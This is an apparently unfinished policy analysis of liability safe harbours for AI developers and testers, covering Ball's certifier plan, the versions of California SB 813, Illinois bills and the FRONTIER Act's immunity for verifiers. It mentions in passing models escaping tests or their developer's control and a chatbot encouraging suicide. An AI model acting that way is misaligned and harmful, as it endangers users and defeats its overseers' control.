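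The example is simplified. If the test missed half of all flaws, testing and fixing would cost $5 million on average and prevent only $5 million of harm, so it would barely be worth doing. The example also assumes that the developer knows its chance of losing in court, which no real developer does. A developer that feared a ruinous verdict might pay more than its average damages for certainty, and so join even with a lower chance of losing.

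The California committee suggested that a certificate might attract developers by winning the trust of customers and government buyers, in which case developers would not need legal protection as an added incentive. A danger that no test can find today might also be detectable in a few years. As long as developers remain liable for harm from that danger, they have a reason to invent a test for it.

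### Dean Ball's case for private certifiers

Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, has made the fullest case for the trade. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, builds on the idea of "regulatory markets" from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. His plan has four main parts:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private certifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
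2. A developer can choose to join a certifier, which audits it once a year against published safety and security standards.
3. A certified developer gets a safe harbour from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.
4. A certifier can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards, and the commission can revoke the licence of a negligent certifier.

Revoking a certifier's licence would remove the liability protection from every developer it covered. Ball hopes this would keep developers from flocking to the most lenient certifier. He wants several certifiers to compete because he expects advanced AI to make new ways of regulating possible and doubts that a single agency would discover them.

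The safe harbour would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, including when a model escapes a test and attacks outsiders, so OpenAI could not have used it as a defence against Hugging Face. Consumer protection statutes would still apply, so the states could have sued OpenAI for deception. In the train station case, however, the bystanders would probably lose unless they could prove at least gross negligence. The plan is less clear about a chatbot that harms its own user, because the developer might argue that the user had misused it.

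Ball also suggests weaker versions. The safe harbour could cover only incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above it. A neutral party would then have to estimate the damage before any lawsuit. Another version would replace the safe harbour with a presumption of reasonable care in all tort cases, though Ball expects some developers would decline to join. *Putting Private Governance into Action*, his essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, instead proposes broader protection, shielding certified developers from all tort liability in the state.

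Ball does not trust courts to make the rules for frontier AI. If legislatures do nothing, Ball expects judges and juries with no particular expertise to write the first substantive ones. The questions they answered would depend on the facts of the cases that happened to reach trial. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce little precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Ball thinks one bad ruling could set American developers back many months in their competition with China.

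He also thinks tort law often makes the wrong company pay. His example is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up that ran partly on Anthropic's models. Someone harmed by a business using Manus would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, whether or not it was much to blame. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of what is paid out in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his plan does not include one. Victims of misuse would get nothing from a certified developer that had merely been careless.

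Ball's broadest argument compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company, because these technologies have so many uses that holding their providers liable for misuse would amount to holding them liable for society's faults in general. Negligence law depends on what a developer could foresee, and Ball asks what a company that sells general intelligence could *not* foresee.

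The comparison with a phone company is weaker than it looks, because a model can supply the plan for a crime rather than just carry the criminal's words. Negligence law also makes developers pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, not for every foreseeable misuse. Even so, Ball fears that courts would in effect hold developers who publish their models' weights strictly liable, because they can always do less to prevent misuse than developers of closed models can. That would depend on whether courts treated publishing the weights as careless in itself, which they have not settled.

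In the newsletter essay, Ball adds that liability can reward a developer for keeping quiet about an unlikely but catastrophic risk it has discovered, because the developer can later argue that the risk was not reasonably foreseeable. The economics of test results suggests that this problem is real, but a safe harbour solves it only if the developer tells its certifier about the risk. The exception for deceitful conduct helps, though someone would still have to find out that the developer had hidden the risk.

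Ball's plan requires developers to meet a safety standard, not just take a test. If the standard required the fix in the worked example, the developer that loses 30% of its cases would not join. Ball expects developers to join because he considers tort liability one of the most severe threats to AI innovation. Developers have little reason to join unless he is right, in which case they have a lot to gain from the trade and victims have about as much to lose.

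### Replies to Ball

Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer who broadly supports private governance, thinks this creates a political problem. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, he points out that developers would join the plan only if liability remained a serious threat. A legislature that adopted it would therefore have a reason to leave bad liability rules in place, and companies in other industries would still be subject to them.

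Leicht also doubts that the plan would work when it mattered most. A developer that believed it was about to release a world-changing model might not care about lawsuits years later and could leave the scheme, and the certifiers would have little power to stop it. Government would still need its own experts for that situation, but might let their skills decline if private bodies handled the routine work. Leicht's doubt about deterrence is close to Weil's point that ordinary damages deter the worst catastrophes least. A voluntary scheme whose only reward is relief from those damages has the same weakness.

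The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a different framework, which combines government testing before release with liability for severe harms and has no blanket safe harbour. It treats that liability as the framework's backstop, but also as the hardest part to define. Ball's version with a $500 million threshold could keep a similar backstop if the protection ended completely above the threshold.

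Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing in Lawfare, only partly agree with Ball's view of the courts. If they had to choose, they would probably prefer regulation by an agency to tort law, but they see an important role for tort law until such regulation exists. A reader of Hyperdimensional objected to another of Ball's proposals, arguing that companies can already use compliance with industry standards as evidence of due care. The reader argued that making compliance an automatic safe harbour would therefore move the law in the industry's favour, so Ball could not fairly call it a compromise.

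In an Institute for Law & AI post, Weil argues that if governments know little about managing AI risk, the case for liability is stronger, because liability makes developers use their own knowledge to avoid paying damages. The strict liability he prefers would answer part of Ball's objection to juries, but it would make Ball's worry about charging developers for everyone's misuse more serious.

Weil's alternative is compulsory insurance. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their certifiers, whereas an insurer would risk its own money on its assessment. Truth on the Market (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, also doubts that certifiers would be independent. A legislature could not easily combine Weil's plan with Ball's. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working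 Group*, comment that insurance probably will not work unless developers also face liability. If a safe harbour removed most claims over misuse, an insurer would have few losses to cover and little reason to check how well the developer had tested for misuse.

Ball became more favourable to courts within months. After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, he acknowledged his many complaints about tort law in Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, but reflected on its purpose of giving injured people redress. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he described a "change of heart regarding the common law". He now expected existing liability to serve the country well for the next few years and perhaps much longer, though he thought it might eventually need profound changes.

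Ball's draft bill accompanying this essay, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would have Congress declare that tort law suits AI better than static regulation or licensing. It would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and would block some state AI laws for three years while leaving general tort law in force. It would have courts consider how a developer had distributed its model and who had controlled the system when the harm occurred, but would not create a safe harbour or change the burden of proof.

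Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the original plan, continued to pursue legal protection in exchange for certification. It had sponsored SB 813 and, according to the California committee, hoped to become a certifier itself. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that, after the bill stalled in 2025, Fathom planned to try again in several states with a different kind of legal protection. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* describes the newer protection as a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer met a heightened standard of care.

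## Bills that offered developers protection for testing or disclosure

On 26 March 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, an unrelated bill he had introduced in February, with a plan for private AI certifiers whose approval would protect companies from lawsuits. The plan's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those certifiers. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 still provided for outside assessors but did not include the protection from lawsuits.

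Two other bills offered developers legal protection for publishing safety information, without requiring outside testing. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have applied to AI tools that professionals use, and Illinois's SB 3444 would have limited liability for the largest disasters.

### What SB 813 offered in March 2025

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects every version of the bill. Under the March 2025 text, California's attorney general would designate one or more private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify that developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices. Each applicant had to submit a plan, and the attorney general would judge whether it kept risk acceptably low by considering:

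- the qualifications of the applicant's staff;
- the quality of the plan, including how rigorous its testing methods were and whether it would produce measurable standards;
- the applicant's independence from the AI industry;
- whether the applicant served a particular part of that industry.

The certifier had to explain in its plan how it would audit developers before and after release, how it would get them to disclose risks and incidents, and which model updates would require a new certificate. The plan also had to cover specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously. The attorney general could accept or reject a plan but not change it.

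A designation lasted three years, after which the certifier could apply again. The attorney general could revoke it earlier if:

- the plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the certifier systematically failed to follow the plan;
- a material change compromised its independence from the industry;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- a model or application that it had certified caused significant harm.

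Under the two-sentence legal protection, a defendant in a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage would have an affirmative defence if the AI model or application was certified at the time of the injury. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and advised clients to include certification in their legal defence planning.

The text did not limit the defence to developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee read it as also protecting companies that deployed a certified system and the system's end users. Even a business that had used the system carelessly could therefore have relied on someone else's certificate.

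Under SB 813, the defence applied if the certificate was in force on the date of the injury, even if the certifier already knew of a danger. If a certifier discovered in June that a model helped people make explosives and withdrew its certificate in July, the developer could still use the defence against anyone injured in between. Three advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, complained that the protection would continue even while the attorney general was removing the certifier's designation. Ball's plan would have ended developers' protection once their certifier lost its licence, but SB 813 did not clearly do so.

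### The case for the bill

The bill opened with legislative findings in support of the trade. According to these findings, lower litigation risk would encourage investment, legal incentives would lead developers to take more care, and expert private bodies could update their standards faster than a government agency could. The findings also predicted a "race to the top" in which developers would compete to be safe and transparent because a certificate would give them a market advantage.

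A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill for similar reasons. They argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate well, and that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government.

This is a reasonable argument for private standards, but if a certificate brings the market advantage claimed in the findings, developers hardly need a defence in court as well. The defence would matter most to a company whose customers did not care about certification, and that company would also have the most reason to choose the least demanding certifier.

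### The Senate Judiciary Committee's objections

The California Senate Judiciary Committee supported having independent experts evaluate developers but objected to the immunity. In an analysis the committee considered on 29 April 2025, its staff wrote that the immunity would leave injured people uncompensated and give companies less reason to take care. For example, a family whose child died after a certified companion chatbot encouraged suicide could lose its claim, even if the legislature passed a separate pending bill that would let families sue.

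The analysis contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set a minimum level of safety, but in the committee's view SB 813 would in practice set a maximum, because a developer would have little financial reason to do more than its certificate required.

The committee also found problems with how the state would choose and supervise certifiers. The bill required the attorney general to consider a certifier's independence from the industry, but set no threshold for it and listed no specific factors. Each certifier would audit its own board, funding and resources every year and report the results. The committee saw no specific provision for the attorney general to monitor certifiers beyond reading these reports.

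Certifiers would compete for customers, so the committee expected some to lower their standards. The only penalty for a certifier's misconduct, however serious, was losing its designation. The bill also allowed a certifier to design its plan for one part of the AI market without restricting its certificates to that part, so a body that specialised in medical software could presumably have certified a general chatbot.

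These gaps were more worrying because Fathom, the bill's sponsor, could benefit from it. Fathom told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organisations with the expertise to qualify. The attorney general had to designate at least one certifier, and the three advocacy groups read this as applying even if no applicant met the minimum requirements. The groups could not identify any American organisation other than Fathom that clearly might qualify. Fathom may have believed in its proposal, but it was also asking the state to create a market in which it might have very few competitors.

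Groups representing technology companies also opposed the bill, although it offered their members protection from lawsuits. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers, and objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to use established international standards bodies and feared that the new certifiers would exclude industry experts. Their opposition suggests that a broad legal defence may not win companies over if they distrust the people who will judge them.

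### How the protection disappeared

McNerney accepted the committee's main criticism and agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The analysis presents the change as a response to the committee's concerns about immunity. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0.

The new version, dated 1 May 2025, protected only developers, so a careless deployer could no longer rely on the certificate. It also required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers.

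California law recognises two kinds of rebuttable presumption. One requires the opposing party to prove that the presumed fact is false. The other requires that party only to produce some evidence against it, after which the jury decides the matter without the presumption. The presumption in SB 813 looks closer to the second kind, because a plaintiff would have needed only admissible contrary evidence to rebut it. Certification would therefore have given a developer almost no protection in a negligence case.

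On 23 May 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills will cost, declined to advance SB 813. It had warned of potentially significant costs for the attorney general's office and the courts. In its analysis, the committee predicted that the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they otherwise would not have. That is hard to follow, because a presumption in the defendant's favour should make suing less attractive. The committee's other prediction, that the presumption could make court proceedings more complex, is more plausible.

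The bill did not move again until 5 January 2026, when McNerney deleted the presumption. Private bodies, now called independent verification organisations (IVOs), would still certify models, but a certificate no longer had any stated effect on a lawsuit. A new state commission, rather than the attorney general, would designate the IVOs. The appropriations committee approved this version by 5 votes to 2, and the Senate passed it by 31 to 7 on 27 January.

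Neither the later committee analysis nor the final floor analysis explains why McNerney deleted the presumption, but the lists of supporters and opponents suggest a possible reason. In April 2025 the opponents included the Consumer Attorneys of California and the three advocacy groups that had urged McNerney to remove the liability shield. None of them appears among the opponents in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), published for a hearing on 1 July. It lists only business groups as opponents, and several AI safety and children's organisations had joined the supporters. Dropping the protection probably removed these earlier opponents and made it easier for others to support the bill.

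Fathom continued to support the bill after the protection was removed. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the January version, and Fathom still supported the bill in August. This support does not show how much developers valued the protection, because an organisation that hopes to become an independent verification organisation benefits from official recognition whether or not its customers get a defence in court.

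The Assembly's June version would have created a seven-member commission to publish two levels of standards, one for basic compliance with state law and another for systems that substantially exceeded it. In July the Assembly's privacy committee added that an audit under the commission's standards would be relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from AI. The committee's analysis attributes a group of amendments that included this provision to feedback from stakeholders, but does not identify who asked for it.

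The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the agency hosting the commission would face unknown continuing costs, probably in the tens of millions of dollars. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission too, along with its power to write standards. The Assembly passed the final version by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed to it by 37 to 0 the same day.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would choose the outside assessors | What their approval or audit would do in a lawsuit |
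|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The attorney general | Defeat the claim, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional |
| 1 May 2025 | The attorney general | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| 5 January 2026 | A new commission | Nothing stated |
| 2 July 2026 | The Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a new commission's criteria | Count as relevant but not conclusive |
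| Signed 9 September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Count as relevant but not conclusive |

### What the signed law does

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology department, has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can gain and lose IVO status. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not provide for a standards commission, although GovBuddy's summary above the text still describes one from an earlier version of the bill.

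The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of a model, employs people with enough technical expertise, and manages its conflicts of interest. An applicant has to disclose the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. Once designated, it must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence.

Legislators weakened the independence rule during the final week. The 24 August version defined an IVO as having no financial dependence on the party it assessed, but amendments two days later removed that definition. The signed law lets an IVO accept payment from the company at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

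That prevents a developer from paying only if it passes. But the developer can still choose its IVO and hire a different one next time, so an IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Barring developers from paying IVOs at all would have required someone else to fund the work, and the law provides no money for it.

The law establishes a way to recognise organisations that can perform independent evaluations, but no developer has to use an IVO or undergo an audit. McNerney's office says, less accurately, that the law establishes the evaluations themselves.

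**The effect of an audit on liability.** Under one subsection, if someone sues claiming that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm, the fact that an audit took place in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law creates no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption, and it does not change the burden of proof.

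A developer could probably have used an audit to show reasonable care even without the new wording, as the Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025. That wording should make it harder for a plaintiff to argue that the audit is irrelevant, and it also stops a developer from arguing that the audit settles the case.

SB 813 could matter more in a strict product liability claim, where the developer's care is not supposed to decide the outcome. In Kim v. Toyota (2018), the California Supreme Court held that evidence of industry custom can be admissible in such a case, depending on what a party uses it to prove. SB 813 applies to any action alleging harm and does not distinguish between negligence and strict liability. A developer might therefore argue that a jury in a product liability case should always hear about its audit. No court has considered this argument yet.

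The provision refers to the fact that someone performed an audit. It does not require the developer to have passed or anyone to have tested the model, because the law defines a covered audit as one that examines internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An earlier draft referred to an audit "on the system or model", but the final text omits those words. A developer might therefore tell a jury about an audit of its internal controls in a case about its model's responses to a teenager. The plaintiff could reply that the audit never examined the danger in question, and could use any bad findings against the developer.

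The standards are also unclear. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to McNerney on 25 August that the bill did not explain who would formally identify a standard or how a court should decide whether it applied to a particular system. The signed law requires working groups to give input on identifying standards but does not resolve this. The provision on lawsuits cannot apply until somebody identifies a standard.

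The alliance was more worried about developers that had not had an audit. It argued that if courts treat audits as relevant, companies may feel forced to get one to protect themselves. It asked the legislature to state that declining an audit could not be used on its own to establish negligence. Legislators amended the bill the next day but did not add this. The law says it creates no liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, so a plaintiff can still argue that skipping an audit was one sign of carelessness among others.

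This pressure is probably the part of the law most likely to increase testing. In the worked example from earlier sections, the developer saves $5 million by not looking for a flaw, because victims of an untested model win only 30% of the time. Telling a jury about an audit would not offset that saving. But the developer would test if juries came to see a missing audit as careless and victims of untested models won more than 80% of the time as a result. One provision in a voluntary scheme would tend to raise that rate, but is unlikely to raise it so far by itself.

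AB 1405, a companion law by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 then allows the state to recognise some auditors as having greater expertise in assessing risk. Anthropic, which supported SB 813, said that ordinary audits check the internal controls a company needs to comply with the law, while an IVO can examine the capabilities and dangers of the model itself.

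The two laws address a problem that had repeatedly come up in California, where legislators removed requirements for independent audits from several AI bills, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One was SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier developers. An earlier draft would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. Business groups had told legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was uncertainty about who could perform them and by what rules.

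The 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers a reward for going to a certifier. The signed law is instead meant to ensure that competent assessors exist. A legislature would need them whether it later chose to reward audits or require them. TechNet reported that Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and that Connecticut had a pilot programme, and objected that developers could face conflicting standards in different states.

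### Illinois: protection for the largest disasters

Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed in April 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer had to have published safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill did not require a certificate or an outside test.

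There is a serious argument for treating enormous disasters differently, because developers and their insurers could not pay for the worst of them. Lawsuits would therefore give victims limited compensation, and the threat of bankruptcy could discourage a company from releasing useful models. Publishing safety reports would also give the public some information it might not otherwise get.

But the bill offered victims no other source of compensation in exchange for their claims. It would also have removed a developer's reason to be careful where the harm was greatest. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $5 billion disaster, and $20 million of reasonable testing and repairs would prevent it. A developer liable for the disaster faces expected damages of $50 million if it skips the work, so it spends the $20 million. Under SB 3444, it could skip the work and owe nothing unless the victims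 proved recklessness.

The bill is less damaging than it first appears because, as Weil pointed out, liability already gives developers little incentive to prevent disasters they could never pay for. It would do the most harm where damages fall between $1 billion and the most the developer can pay, which is now a very wide range for the richest companies.

With the threshold, a developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of property damage could also owe all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion could owe nothing. If the damage was close to the threshold, the developer would have a reason to argue that it was greater than the victims claimed. One version of Ball's proposal instead gives certified developers the most protection when the damage is below a threshold.

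As with any recklessness threshold, a developer that never tested for a danger would be safer in court than one that found it and released the model anyway. Requiring safety reports would help only if someone checked that they were accurate and they had to cover the dangers that matter, since a developer can publish an honest report about very little testing.

The Illinois legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, in May 2026, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is now law and applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and from 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year.

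The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs. According to the Assembly privacy committee's summary of the bill, the auditor must state in its report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also disclose conflicts of interest and describe its methods. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, and the developer gives the public a high-level summary.

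The summary of SB 315 mentions no protection from lawsuits in return for any of this. A finding that the developer broke its own safety framework could even help a plaintiff prove carelessness. But the audit, like the one under the White House Accord, does not directly test whether the model itself is dangerous.

OpenAI's support for SB 315 shows that at least one large developer will accept compulsory outside audits without a liability shield, even though it had asked for one only weeks earlier. This weakens the claim that developers need legal protection before they will give outsiders access. It is weaker evidence about voluntary testing, because a company that volunteers bears the cost and legal risk alone, whereas SB 315 puts the same duty on every rival above the revenue threshold. OpenAI may also have thought that some audit law was likely to pass and preferred this one.

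### The RISE Act: protection when professionals use AI

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act in June 2025. It would give an AI developer immunity from civil lawsuits over errors its product makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. If a hospital's AI system missed a tumour, for example, the patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice but could not sue the developer.

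To qualify, a developer would have to do three things:

1. publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model and how well the model performs, along with the specification that sets out how the model should behave;
2. give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limitations, failures and appropriate uses;
3. update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure.

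The developer could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified doing so in writing. It would lose its immunity if it engaged in reckless or wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The Act would not protect frontier developers from most of the lawsuits they face now, because the teenagers and other users in those cases were talking to a chatbot without a professional involved.

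The case for this trade is that a trained professional can judge an AI system's advice and already owes the client a duty of care. Better information would help the professional decide when to trust the system. In medicine, the trade works best for errors that a doctor can recognise. It works badly if the system is usually more accurate than the doctor, or if the doctor has no practical way to check its answer. The doctor would then be liable for the system's mistakes despite having the least control over its design.

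The duty to disclose new failures gives the RISE Act one advantage over SB 3444. A developer that discovers a flaw can keep its immunity by telling professionals about it within 30 days, so discovering the flaw costs it much less. In the worked example, the developer refused even a free test because it might have to pay $30 million for a fix. Under the RISE Act, it could accept the test and publish the result. But it would have little legal reason to pay for the fix and could keep selling the flawed system with a warning, so whether it fixed the flaw would depend largely on whether hospitals stopped buying the system.

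The Act does not require a developer to look for failures, and nobody outside the company has to check its model card. Congress has not passed the bill, which will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What each bill asked for and what it gave

| Bill | What it asked of developers | What it gave them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A certificate from a private body, with continuing supervision | A defence to injury and property damage claims, except for intentional misconduct | McNerney replaced the defence with a presumption |
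| SB 813, May 2025 | The same, under stronger rules on conflicts of interest | A presumption of reasonable care that contrary evidence could overcome | McNerney deleted the presumption |
| SB 813, as signed | Nothing compulsory | Recognition that an audit is relevant evidence | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 3444 | Published safety reports | Protection from liability for critical harms, except intentional or reckless ones | The legislature passed SB 315 |
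| SB 315 | A published safety framework and an annual independent audit | No liability protection | Law, with audits from 2028 |
| RISE Act | Published model information and prompt disclosure of new failures | Immunity for errors when professionals use the product | Not passed |

The bills that offered protection did not match it to the scrutiny they required. SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for the worst disasters in return for reports they wrote themselves. The first version of SB 813 required much more, since a certifier had to inspect the developer's work and could withdraw its approval. SB 315 is the only law in the table that requires developers to undergo an outside audit, and it offers them no protection.

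## Federal proposals that protect the tester and not the developer

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to accept outside assessment, but would protect only the assessors from lawsuits. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party.

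The bill came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the draft already included audits by independent verification organisations, overseen by the Commerce Department. It would also have imposed a three-year block on state laws regulating AI models. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so its drafters split it up and put the rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act.

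### What the largest developers would have to do

The text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the verifiers. A developer would need one if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The process would then run as follows:

1. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.
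2. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any weaknesses and recommending corrections.
3. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do about them.
4. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must include this in its own report to the Under Secretary.
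5. The developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the verifier's report.

A developer that refuses to hire a verifier, denies it access or ignores its findings would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The US attorney general could sue to collect the penalties, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

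The bill's verification goes further than the audits in the White House Accord or Illinois's SB 315, because the verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough as well as whether the developer follows its own rules. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks, partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute.

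However, the bill's own standard is fairly weak, because it accepts safeguards if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the SB 3444 example, the developer could prevent $50 million of expected harm by spending $20 million on testing and repairs. If the model also had $1 billion of expected benefits, these would outweigh the risk even if the developer skipped the work. A verifier could approve that model, although a jury could reasonably find the developer negligent. The Under Secretary could write stricter minimum rules, but until then negligence law would sometimes require more of a developer than its verifier does.

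The bill also clearly requires the developer to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but not to carry them out. The Under Secretary may write rules on when corrections are compulsory. Without such rules, the main power to force a change is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce can issue only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

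Fathom (2026), the non-profit behind the original SB 813, welcomed the bill but asked for tools to make companies close gaps earlier. Lawsuits by victims could put some pressure on companies to do so. The bill exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests but does not make them privileged, so a victim suing the developer could still seek them in discovery. The developer could not prevent such reports from being written, because the assessment is compulsory.

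### The verifier's immunity in section 5(q)

Testers can already be liable to people they have never met. In Hanberry v. Hearst Corp. (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that had the magazine's seal of approval. In Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp. (1967), a federal court in Delaware held that Underwriters Laboratories could be liable if it had carelessly approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded. A victim of an AI disaster could make a similar argument against a verifier that had carelessly approved the developer's safeguards.

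Section 5(q) would end most such claims. A verifier that held a licence when it assessed a model would be immune, under federal and state law, from all claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk in that model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a listed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

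The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the verifier caused by wilful misconduct. The bill borrows the definition from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, which protects those who make and supply vaccines and other countermeasures in a public health emergency. Under that law, wilful misconduct means an act or omission that someone takes:

- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
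- knowingly, without legal or factual justification; and
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm will very probably outweigh the benefit.

A claimant must prove all three, and the 2005 law states that this test is stricter than recklessness. Under the FRONTIER Act, the proof would also have to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". A verifier that had followed the Act and all applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

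Suppose a verifier is behind schedule, skips half of its planned tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and certifies that its report omits nothing important. The model then helps a criminal injure 200 people. The verifier lied, but its lawyers could argue that it only wanted to meet a deadline and that it thought a disaster very unlikely, and the injured people would lose their case if the court accepted either argument.

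Victims would also struggle to find out what had happened. In a lawsuit against a verifier, the bill allows no discovery until the verifier has had a chance to ask for dismissal and the judge has ruled on any such request. The victims would have to describe deliberate wrongdoing in enough detail to survive that request before they could demand the verifier's internal emails. This limit doesn't apply to lawsuits against the developer, so they could sue the developer first and try to get the verifier's records through that case.

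| What happened | Can victims sue the developer? | Can victims sue the verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier carelessly missed a danger, and the model injured 200 people | Yes | No |
| The verifier deliberately hid the danger, and the model injured 200 people | Yes | Yes, with clear and convincing proof of wilful misconduct |
| The verifier deliberately hid the danger, and the model caused $2 billion of property damage but no injuries | Yes | No |
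| A chatbot the verifier had assessed harmed one teenager | Yes | The immunity does not apply, so state law decides |

The third row is the hardest to defend. If a verifier knowingly concealed a flaw that let a model shut down a hospital network's computers, victims could recover nothing from the verifier unless someone died or suffered a serious physical injury. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting facts, but its fines apply only to developers. A dishonest verifier would risk losing its licence and perhaps prosecution, since lying to a federal agency is a crime.

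Some testers might get no protection. The bill also requires a wider group of developers, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and $50 million of revenue over three years, to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Section 5(q) does not cover those auditors. It is also unclear whether it covers a specialist that a verifier hires for part of an assessment, such as a small laboratory that tests models for hacking ability, because the bill puts a subcontractor "in the place of" the verifier but grants the immunity to licensed verifiers.

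The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the verifiers' duties and the developers' penalties but leaves out the immunity.

### Whether verifiers need the immunity

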